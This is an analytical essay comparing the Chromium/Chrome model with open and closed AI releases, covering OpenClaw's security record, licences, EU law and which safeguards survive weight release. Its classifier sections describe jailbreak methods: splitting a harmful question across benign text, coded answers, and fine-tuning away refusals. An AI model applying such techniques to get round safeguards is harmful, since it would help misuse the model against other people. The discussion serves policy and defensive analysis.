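Getting a published fix to users requires servers to distribute updates, a program on each user's computer to install them, and staff who can test and release the fix within days. In Chrome, these belong to the closed product. An AI developer with the same arrangement would protect its own customers first, while downstream projects would have to build their own update services or leave their users exposed for longer.

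The developer could reduce that difference by giving downstream projects early access to security reports, as Chromium does. It could also prepare security fixes privately and publish them only when the updated product is ready. That would remove the wait between publication and release, but outsiders could no longer check a fix before it shipped, and downstream projects without early access would start applying it later.

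If the agent depends on a model on the developer's servers, the developer could also refuse requests from versions with a serious flaw. Users would then have to update to keep using it, although someone could alter a copy to report a false version number. The developer has no such control over published weights because it cannot recall them.

### Would closed code be safer?

Closed programs have a patch gap as well. Attackers can compare the compiled versions of a program from before and after an update, though this usually takes more work than reading source code. An agent program written in a scripting language may be fairly readable even if its developer never publishes the source. Keeping the code closed hides a fix until its release, but gives much less protection afterwards. Hiding fixes until release also helps less when a developer can release them faster. In the table, it would remove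 3.5 days of exposure with weekly releases, but only 1.75 days with two releases a week.

Closed code also gets fewer outside checks. Outsiders found two of the five critical flaws listed for Chrome 153, and Google's staff and systems found the other three. After Microsoft moved Edge to Chromium, many more people reported vulnerabilities in Edge. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* (2026) describes how an outsider found a flaw that Google confirmed attackers were exploiting. Hiding fixes does not protect users from attackers who find a flaw themselves.

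The age of that code and the 13-year-old flaw that Google found also suggest that publishing code does not mean anyone will examine it closely. Examining code takes much less work with AI, and the owner of closed code can use the same models on its source while attackers have only the compiled program. That weakens the case for relying on outsiders, at least for a company with Google's resources. By March 2026 Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and it changed its reward programme to favour reports that added to what it was already finding. A smaller developer would probably gain more from outside help.

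Publishing the source code of agent software is easiest to justify when the developer can deliver a fix within days and get nearly everyone to install it. If users have to update the software themselves, attackers have much more time to exploit the flaw that each public fix reveals.

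## How do AI developers already divide open from closed parts?

AI developers separate open from closed parts in different places. Some publish the agent software and keep the model on their own servers. Others release a model's weights but not the data and code that produced them, and a few release nearly everything. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, is probably the closest so far to a deliberate copy of the Chromium and Chrome split, since its creator brought up the two browsers while deciding which AI company to join.

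### What developers publish and what they keep

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are programming agents that read files, edit them and run commands from a terminal window. Both companies published the source under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence much like Chromium's but with an explicit grant of patent rights. The companies keep the models on their own servers. OpenAI also kept closed its Codex web service and its extension for code editors. Users can connect Codex CLI to other models, including ones on their own computers, so someone who dislikes OpenAI's terms can keep the program and change the model. Anthropic did not publish the source of its rival agent, Claude Code, although the code leaked in 2026.

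After testing how dangerous fine-tuning could make its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI released their weights under the Apache 2.0 license in August 2025, but not their training data or training code. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept fully closed.

Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France and Amazon have also released weights this way. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

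Licences for weights vary more than licences for agent software. Moonshot released Kimi K2, an earlier model, in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. Google, by contrast, doesn't let other companies use Chrome's name and logo on their browsers.

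The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, goes much further. For Olmo 3, in November 2025, it published the weights, the training data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training. NVIDIA came close with Nemotron 3, committing to release the weights, the training software and all the data except what it had no right to redistribute.

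| Release | What the developer publishes | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) | Source code of the agent software | The models and hosted services |
| OpenClaw | Source code of the agent software | No model of its own; users choose one |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), Mistral Large 4, Ergo (Amazon) | Weights | Training data and training code |
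| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Weights, training code and much of the data | Data it may not redistribute |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions | Almost nothing |

Most of these choices fit what each organisation sells. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run models, so free models help its business much as a free browser helps Google's. OpenAI sells access to models, and a free agent program brings it customers. Ai2 does not depend on selling a model. It is harder to explain this way why some companies release weights and also sell hosted access to the same models, because anyone with enough hardware can use those weights to compete with them.

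### OpenClaw and the Chromium comparison

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had run a PDF software company for 13 years, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It took him about an hour to connect WhatsApp to an existing coding agent. He first called the program Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and settled on OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. By 26 August, the project had about 388,000 stars (user bookmarks), 81,000 forks and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

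OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through ordinary chat services. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes its parts. A component called the Gateway passes each message to the agent runtime, which adds stored memory and any installed "skills" (instruction files often written by strangers) and sends everything to a model. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, a process on the user's computer can carry it out. The model may run locally or come from Anthropic, OpenAI or another supplier.

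In February 2026, Steinberger was talking to both Meta and OpenAI about a job. His main condition was that OpenClaw stay open source, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* (at 2 hours 22 minutes). He added, "Maybe it's gonna be a model like Chrome and Chromium", and said the project was too important to give to a company.

Steinberger explained why he did not want to found a company around the project. The obvious business would be a paid version that was safe for workplaces. But if a volunteer then offered code for an audit log, which records what an agent has done, the owner would have a reason to keep it out of the free version, because companies pay for that sort of feature. This is the usual conflict in open core, and Google mostly avoids it because it charges nothing for Chrome. Steinberger also considered a licence that restricted commercial use, but he thought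 the number of contributors would make the change very difficult, and he wanted the software to be free without conditions. He was losing, by his own estimate, "between 10 and 20K a month" on the project.

Steinberger chose OpenAI. On 15 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would be housed in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete, that OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him spend time on the project. He also wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use, which he said would take access to the newest models and more thought about safety.

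### Who runs the foundation

The OpenClaw Foundation announced itself in July 2026 as an American non-profit that would keep the code under the MIT licence. It started with six full-time engineers and four operations staff. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. The foundation wrote in its announcement that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones."

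Steinberger has the final say on the open base and works for OpenAI, which sells closed AI products. He also leads Claw Labs, an OpenAI team whose work he describes in OpenClaw's post about security as "shared product improvements." Google's engineers are in a similar position with Chromium, but many code owners share the power there.

The foundation reduces some of the risk. Red Hat, a founding member that sells support for open-source software, says it joined because people worry that a single corporate backer will tighten a popular project's licence or move features into a paid version. A non-profit with several donors and a stated commitment to the MIT licence is less likely to do either, and if it broke that commitment, anyone could continue from the last free version. The foundation has less influence over the code's direction. It has convened councils on subjects such as agent identity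 and enterprise deployment, but according to the announcement, Steinberger still makes the decisions.

Development also works differently than it does at Chromium. Steinberger alone made about 6,600 commits in January 2026, working with several AI agents at once. Outsiders have since proposed thousands of changes, many written by agents, and a few contributors submitted hundreds each. According to GitHub, some people copied other contributors' proposals to build a record of accepted work, because the maintainers had been treating that record as a sign of trustworthiness. The maintainers now ask for transcripts, screenshots and evidence of testing, and often rewrite a change themselves. An AI developer that opened its agent software could expect many contributions, but it would have to pay people to sort through them.

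OpenClaw also lacks the part of the browser arrangement that Steinberger had in mind, a closed product like Chrome, which comes from the company that runs Chromium. OpenClaw's best-known closed product comes from Microsoft, as Edge does, and the foundation named no OpenAI equivalent of Chrome in its announcement.

The model's supplier has a separate kind of control. Steinberger told Fridman about a friend who used OpenClaw with a $200-a-month Anthropic subscription until Anthropic blocked him under its rules on subscription use. He could change models within OpenClaw, and he switched to a cheaper one from MiniMax, a Chinese developer.

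### OpenClaw's security record

Researchers and users reported many flaws in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or just over six a day. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and the versions it affects. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and 150 more followed in the last 12 days of February, before developers had finished fixing the first group. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger said OpenClaw had received 1,142 advisories, 99 of them marked critical, and that about 469 had been published and 60% closed.

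These numbers partly reflect how hard people were looking. OpenClaw was new and famous, and AI had made it easier to search code for flaws, as it did for Chrome. But OpenClaw's design made the flaws more serious. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents of this kind run with all the privileges of the user who starts them and have no internal barrier to contain a fault in one component. OpenClaw could run tools inside a container, a closed-off environment on the same computer, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that the program did not enforce this isolation itself, so its strength depended on how each user had configured the container software.

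About half of the 470 advisories concerned two parts of the system, the Gateway (121) and the connections to chat services (119). Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads. Most of the known flaws were therefore in ordinary code, which developers can fix by the usual methods. The count of 11 probably understates the trouble that models cause, because an agent may obey a malicious e-mail without any identifiable bug that an advisory could describe.

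In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied security concerns reported by users. They used two language models to narrow more than 25,000 Reddit posts to 1,218 candidates, then read those by hand and kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern. They added 180 issues from OpenClaw's own repository. In total, they identified 521 instances of 59 kinds of weakness, mostly failures of access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. They did not test whether anyone could exploit these weaknesses, so the figures count categorized complaints, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

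Open code helped researchers search for flaws systematically. Zhang and colleagues used 229 advisories about OpenClaw's source to write rules for two programs that scan code for suspicious patterns, then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. The first scanner found 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones. The second went from 13.8% to 75.1%. On current code the new rules also raised many false alarms, so a person still has to check the results.

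### The protections that companies added

OpenClaw's users had already worked out much of what a safer version would need. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments and sorted them into seven strategies: give the agent as few permissions as possible, isolate it, monitor it, check third-party components, manage credentials carefully, require human approval, and restrict network access.

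Microsoft's Scout, a workplace assistant launched on 2 June 2026, does something about each of these. According to Microsoft (2026), every Scout agent has its own identity in the customer's staff directory, so the organisation can trace its actions. The agent's credentials cover only the task at hand and do not appear in logs. The agent can reach only approved resources and destinations, and a person may have to approve sensitive actions. Scout also applies the customer's existing data-protection rules before it sends or writes anything.

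An article in Microsoft's Command Line magazine explains that these controls sit outside the agent, so a manipulated agent should be unable to switch them off. Microsoft takes in every software package through its own signed supply chain. It runs the agent in a container that it treats as untrusted, and keeps identity, access tokens and policy outside that container. Each tool call, model request and network connection must pass through Microsoft's controls. Administrators supervise all of this from a central console.

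That is a sensible design, but the description of it comes from Microsoft, and Scout began as an experimental release for selected customers. Outsiders cannot check Scout's code as Zhang and colleagues checked OpenClaw's.

Other companies make more of their protections open. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with Nemotron models and OpenShell, a runtime meant to confine the agent, and Red Hat is extending OpenShell from single computers to large clusters. On Windows, OpenClaw uses MXC, a Microsoft technology for securing agents on PCs, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided its Codex Security tool to look for flaws.

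Microsoft has also contributed code for checking whether an OpenClaw installation meets an organisation's security rules. The code lets other users find a bad configuration but does not give them Scout's identity system. Steinberger told GitHub that companies do not usually try to contribute back, and that many maintain their own fork instead.

At the end of August, OpenClaw 2.0 added many similar features to the open base: stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls, better handling of secrets, and auditing. Auditing was roughly the example Steinberger had used in February to explain why a company would be tempted to hold features back from the free version. This is only one release, but it is some evidence that keeping the base in a non-profit eases the conflict he described.

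Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, concluded that OpenClaw increasingly had the security features businesses wanted, but that they were not necessarily switched on by default. The maintainers had found that tighter restrictions brought complaints from users and looser ones risked security incidents. A company that sells a closed product to cautious employers can choose strict settings for everyone, but the open base also has to suit hobbyists who want the agent to do as much as possible.

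### Do these releases count as open source?

The agent programs OpenClaw, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are open source in the same sense as Chromium, even if the models they call are not. Each uses the MIT or Apache licence. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, approved both licences long ago.

Models needed a new definition of open source because a licence on the weights alone does not give people everything they need to study and change a model. In October 2024 the OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to change it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and detailed information about the training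 data.

The third requirement caused most of the argument. The developer must describe the data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but does not have to release the data itself. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list any data that is publicly available or for sale from others, and say where to get it.

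The OSI allowed developers to withhold training data because the law often prevents them from republishing it. Medical records are private, and much of the text on the web is under copyright. A stricter rule would have excluded any model trained on hospital records, even if its developers were open about everything else.

Critics found the definition either too weak or too strict. Bradley Kuhn, the free software advocate who had criticised open core in 2010, objected that it erodes the meaning of "open source" by not requiring the data itself. His objection has a practical basis, because a description of the data can help someone build a similar model, but nobody can use it to check for certain what the original model learned from. The OSI's definition still requires far more than most developers provide. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, also rejected the definition, and Llama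 falls well short of its requirements.

By this standard gpt-oss is not open source, despite its Apache licence, because OpenAI published neither the training code nor a full account of the data. The same goes for any other model in the table whose developer released only the weights. Olmo qualifies, and the OSI named an earlier version among the few models that passed while it was testing the definition. Nemotron is harder to classify. NVIDIA leaves out some of the data, which the standard allows if NVIDIA describes that data fully, but the licence matters too. NVIDIA's general licence for open models, as it stood in 2025, ended a user's rights if they removed a model's guardrails without adding a comparable replacement. That may be a reasonable safety condition, but it is hard to reconcile with a freedom to change the system and use it for any purpose.

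### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts open-source developers from some of the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require training code or the detailed account of data that the OSI wants, so a model such as gpt-oss could qualify without being open source by the OSI's definition.

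Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model does not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences require one above 700 million monthly users. The Act's recitals also exclude components that a developer charges for or "otherwise monetises", for instance through paid support, so a developer planning an open-core business would need to check that condition carefully.

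The exemption is modest. A qualifying developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators can request, or the separate documentation for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Even this relief ends for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the line. A common estimate of training compute is

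$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. One with a trillion parameters in total, of which 40 billion are active, would need about $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations for 40 trillion tokens, just below the threshold. At 50 trillion tokens it would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and cross it. Later stages of training count towards the total as well.

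Above the threshold, an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one. It has to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties fit published weights poorly, because there is little left to steal and the developer cannot correct downloaded copies after an incident. Some responsibility can pass to downstream projects. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, though most fine-tuning uses far less.

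The Act treats AI systems separately from models. It largely exempts systems released under open-source licences, unless they fall under its high-risk or prohibited categories or its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. An open agent can therefore be exempt from most of the Act's duties while the model it calls is not. A company that builds a closed product on that agent cannot claim the exemption for the product.

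## Which safety measures would stay behind in the closed product?

A company that runs a frontier model on its own servers can protect it in eight main ways. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, give it standing instructions, and use classifiers, separate models that check inputs and outputs and flag or block some of them. It can also limit who uses the service and how much, look for patterns across conversations, respond to incidents, and update the system or withdraw access. If the company released the weights, only the effects of the filtering and refusal training would go with them. The standing instructions are easy to copy, but the other five measures depend on servers, staff and records that the company would keep.

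Releasing only the agent software would change much less. Requests to the developer's model would still pass through the developer's servers and be subject to the same checks, even if someone else had rewritten the program. If the user connects the program to another model, the safeguards are whatever that model's supplier provides.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer filters training data by removing documents on dangerous subjects, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so that the model learns less about them. Whatever the model did not learn is missing from every copy. Downstream projects cannot redo the filtering without training a new model, which is far too expensive for most of them, but they can try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on the missing material.

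Developers use examples and feedback in later training to teach a model to refuse certain requests. This behaviour is also part of the weights, so a downstream project inherits it and can remove it by fine-tuning, possibly by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training with small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often missed. A downstream project therefore has to test the refusals again each time it fine-tunes the model.

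Refusals alone are weak protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Claude without classifiers blocked only 14% of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts. The test used only jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show how often Claude would refuse plainly worded harmful requests.

The developer puts standing instructions in the system prompt, a text placed ahead of each conversation. They include a description of the product the model is part of and guidance on handling sensitive subjects. The weights do not contain the system prompt, although published agent software might. A downstream project can easily write its own, but anyone who runs the model can delete it. A system prompt therefore helps a company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers, but it does not restrain someone with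 a private copy.

### How classifiers work, and how well

Developers have published more evidence about classifiers than about most other service safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. The company wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The researchers used the rules to generate many artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them, one to check what the user typed and one to check the model's answer as it appeared.

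Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in the company's test from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden questions. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

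Later testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking material, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, but another left it at 49%, so a better attack might reduce the model's capability less.

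*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded by replacing the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This made coded answers easier to catch but took 50% more computation. To reduce that, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that reads everything first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, a "probe" does that first check. As a model processes each token, it produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the probe combines into a probability of harm:

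$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not block an answer. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

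| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

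A "serious flaw" here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The savings in computing are large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

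Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the paid programme did find some for the version with two classifiers, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design.

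### What classifiers cost users and downstream projects

Classifiers also block legitimate work, sometimes on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but at launch it affected almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional drug development.

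The substitution can be noticeable. In a test of AI agents described in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to the weaker model, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. A biologist with a downloaded copy of the model would avoid these interruptions, which is an advantage of open weights.

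A downstream project could build its own classifiers. The method is public, and open-weight models are available to fine-tune. Probes are easier to build for someone who has the weights, because customers of a hosted model cannot see its activations. Running the finished system adds about 1% extra computing, by Anthropic's estimate for one of its larger models.

Testing is likely to be the hard part. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, roughly one person's working year, and the company also had data from several earlier rounds. A business that hosts an open-weight model could probably do this much testing, but a volunteer project probably could not. The original developer could save them this work by publishing its own classifiers, but attackers could then practise on those classifiers. Whoever builds the classifiers, they would only restrain people who cannot switch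 them off.

### Accounts, limits and monitoring

Anthropic uses account checks to decide which safeguards a customer gets. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

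Such checks are limited by what the developer knows about its customers. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to both models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can make, which matters because breaking a well-guarded model takes many attempts. Anthropic's testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious flaw in the newest classifiers. An ordinary customer who sent even a few thousand requests about nerve agents would risk losing the account long before finding such a flaw, whereas someone with a private copy can keep trying indefinitely.

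Providers monitor traffic for misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including requests made through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI's account bans of October 2026 show what such records make possible. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two influence campaigns. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications.

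Many journalists use ChatGPT for the same things, so little in a single exchange would justify a classifier blocking it. The pattern becomes visible when someone can connect the requests to the accounts that made them. The Russian operators also seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about their own work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI could read these descriptions of the campaign, which no AI company would have seen if the operators had used a downloaded model.

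The bans also show that this protection can be slow and can be evaded. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get in. The earliest of the Iranian articles OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, more than a year before the company announced the bans.

A company that hosts a released model can add accounts, usage limits and stored records with ordinary software. Hiring investigators costs more, and a small host sees only the part of a misuse campaign that runs on its own service. Someone running the model privately has no reason to monitor their own use.

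### Incident response and the duty to report

A developer automatically gets usage data from a model it hosts, because the model runs on its servers, but downloaded weights send nothing back. Published agent software could include telemetry, but others could remove it, just as Chromium on Linux leaves out Chrome's crash reports and usage statistics.

The data are useful only if someone acts on them. In mid-2026, Anthropic was setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and invited outside researchers to submit any jailbreaks they found in Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company and several partners were drafting a scale to rate each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic promised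 to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report one within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

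These deadlines are of little use unless the developer learns of the incident. A company that hosts its model can search its records and often reconstruct what a user did. A company that released the weights might read about the incident in the news, or never hear of it, and so meet every deadline while reporting almost nothing. California also accepts reports from the public, but this helps only if someone outside the company notices the incident and knows which model was involved. New York's revenue threshold excludes most downstream projects, even though they may be the only ones with records.

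The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges the same difficulty. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages open-weight developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

### Updates and withdrawal

Anthropic used both of these powers within a month of releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. The new classifier also flagged harmless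 programming requests more often.

Customers did not have to install anything and could not decline the change. If Anthropic had released the weights, copies would have kept working throughout. The company could have published the new classifier, but the people it was meant to stop would not have installed it.

Withdrawing a model harms everyone else who uses it. Customers lost access for almost three weeks because of a technique that exposed nothing unusual in Anthropic's own tests. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. A hospital or government that depends on a model has good reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off.

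### The same inventory for a browser

The sandbox, one of Chromium's main protections, is part of the open-source code. Chromium runs the code that handles web pages in separate processes with very few permissions. These processes cannot freely open the user's files or start other programs. They have to send requests to a more trusted part of the browser, which checks them. An attacker who takes over the page-handling code therefore usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Edge, Brave and other projects built on Chromium get the sandbox along with the code, as long as they build and configure it properly.

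The code for Safe Browsing is also in the open base, but the service runs on Google's servers. Chromium's security FAQ describes it as mainly a blocklist of sites known to spread malware or steal passwords, and the browser also asks the service about many downloads. Linux distributions kept access to Safe Browsing when Google closed off Chrome sync in 2021. Google's general terms allow only non-commercial use of the Safe Browsing interface and refer businesses to a paid service, Web Risk. A large browser maker can negotiate its own arrangement. Microsoft runs a separate service, SmartScreen, for Edge.

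| AI safeguard | Goes with released weights? | What a downstream project needs to rebuild it | Nearest equivalent in the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | A new model | None |
| Trained refusals | Yes, but fine-tuning can remove them | Examples, fine-tuning and tests | Sandbox (open base) |
| System prompt | No | A page or more of text | Default settings (mostly open base) |
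| Classifiers | No | A small model, training examples and long testing | Safe Browsing (open code, Google's list and servers) |
| Account checks and rate limits | No | Its own hosted service | API keys and sign-in (Google's servers) |
| Monitoring across conversations | No | Stored records and investigators | None |
| Telemetry and incident response | No | Reporting code, many users and staff on call | Crash reports (closed), security fixes (public) |
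| Updates and withdrawal | No | Control of the servers, or an updater that users accept | Automatic updater (closed product) |

Browser safety measures are only loosely equivalent to AI ones because they protect different people. The sandbox and Safe Browsing protect the user from hostile websites, and most users want that protection, so publishing the code does not weaken it much. Refusals, classifiers and account bans protect other people from the user, who may want to remove those measures.

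Chromium is not designed to protect against someone who is logged in to the computer as its user. According to its FAQ, "there is no way for Chrome (or any application) to defend" against such a person, who can change any file or program. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has the same control over them.

Agent software has both kinds of protection. Some features serve the user, such as asking before deleting files or confining tools to a closed-off part of the computer. A developer can publish the code for these, much as Google publishes the sandbox. OpenClaw 2.0 already includes several of them in its open base.

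### One request to two copies of a model

Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, disguised as a riddle in which the chemicals have code names. On a hosted service, all eight layers of protection have a chance to work. The person first needs an account in good standing. The system prompt may include an instruction to be careful with chemistry, and the model may recognise the riddle and refuse. A classifier compares the riddle with the answer and can stop the answer partway through. If it doesn't, the model may still lack some of the details because they were filtered out of its training data. Afterwards, the company's staff may find the exchange in its records, close the account, report the incident if it is serious enough, and train the classifier to recognise similar riddles.

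A downloaded copy of the model keeps only two safety measures, the filtered training data and the trained refusals. Users can leave out the system prompt, and there is no account or record of what they try. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which leaves at most the filtered data.

Anthropic's 2025 results give a rough idea of the difference. Out of 1,000 jailbreak attempts like those in its test, the model alone would refuse 140 and answer 860. With the first classifiers in place, 44 would succeed. The classifiers therefore stop 816 of the 860 attempts that get past the model, or about 95%. If each attempt were an independent draw, the average number needed for one success would be

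$$\frac{1}{0.86} \approx 1.2 \quad \text{without classifiers, and} \quad \frac{1}{0.044} \approx 23 \quad \text{with them.}$$

Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might need fewer than 23 attempts. But on a hosted service, the developer could see each failure and close the account before the attacker succeeded. These figures also leave out fine-tuning, which the developer can interfere with on a hosted service but not on the downloaded copy.

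### Is misuse protection mostly on the service side?

Six of the eight layers stay behind, but that count doesn't measure how much protection each one gives. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are better evidence because they share the same weights. Publishing Fable's weights would therefore also publish Mythos. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners because of what it could do in cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public because of its safeguards. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks.

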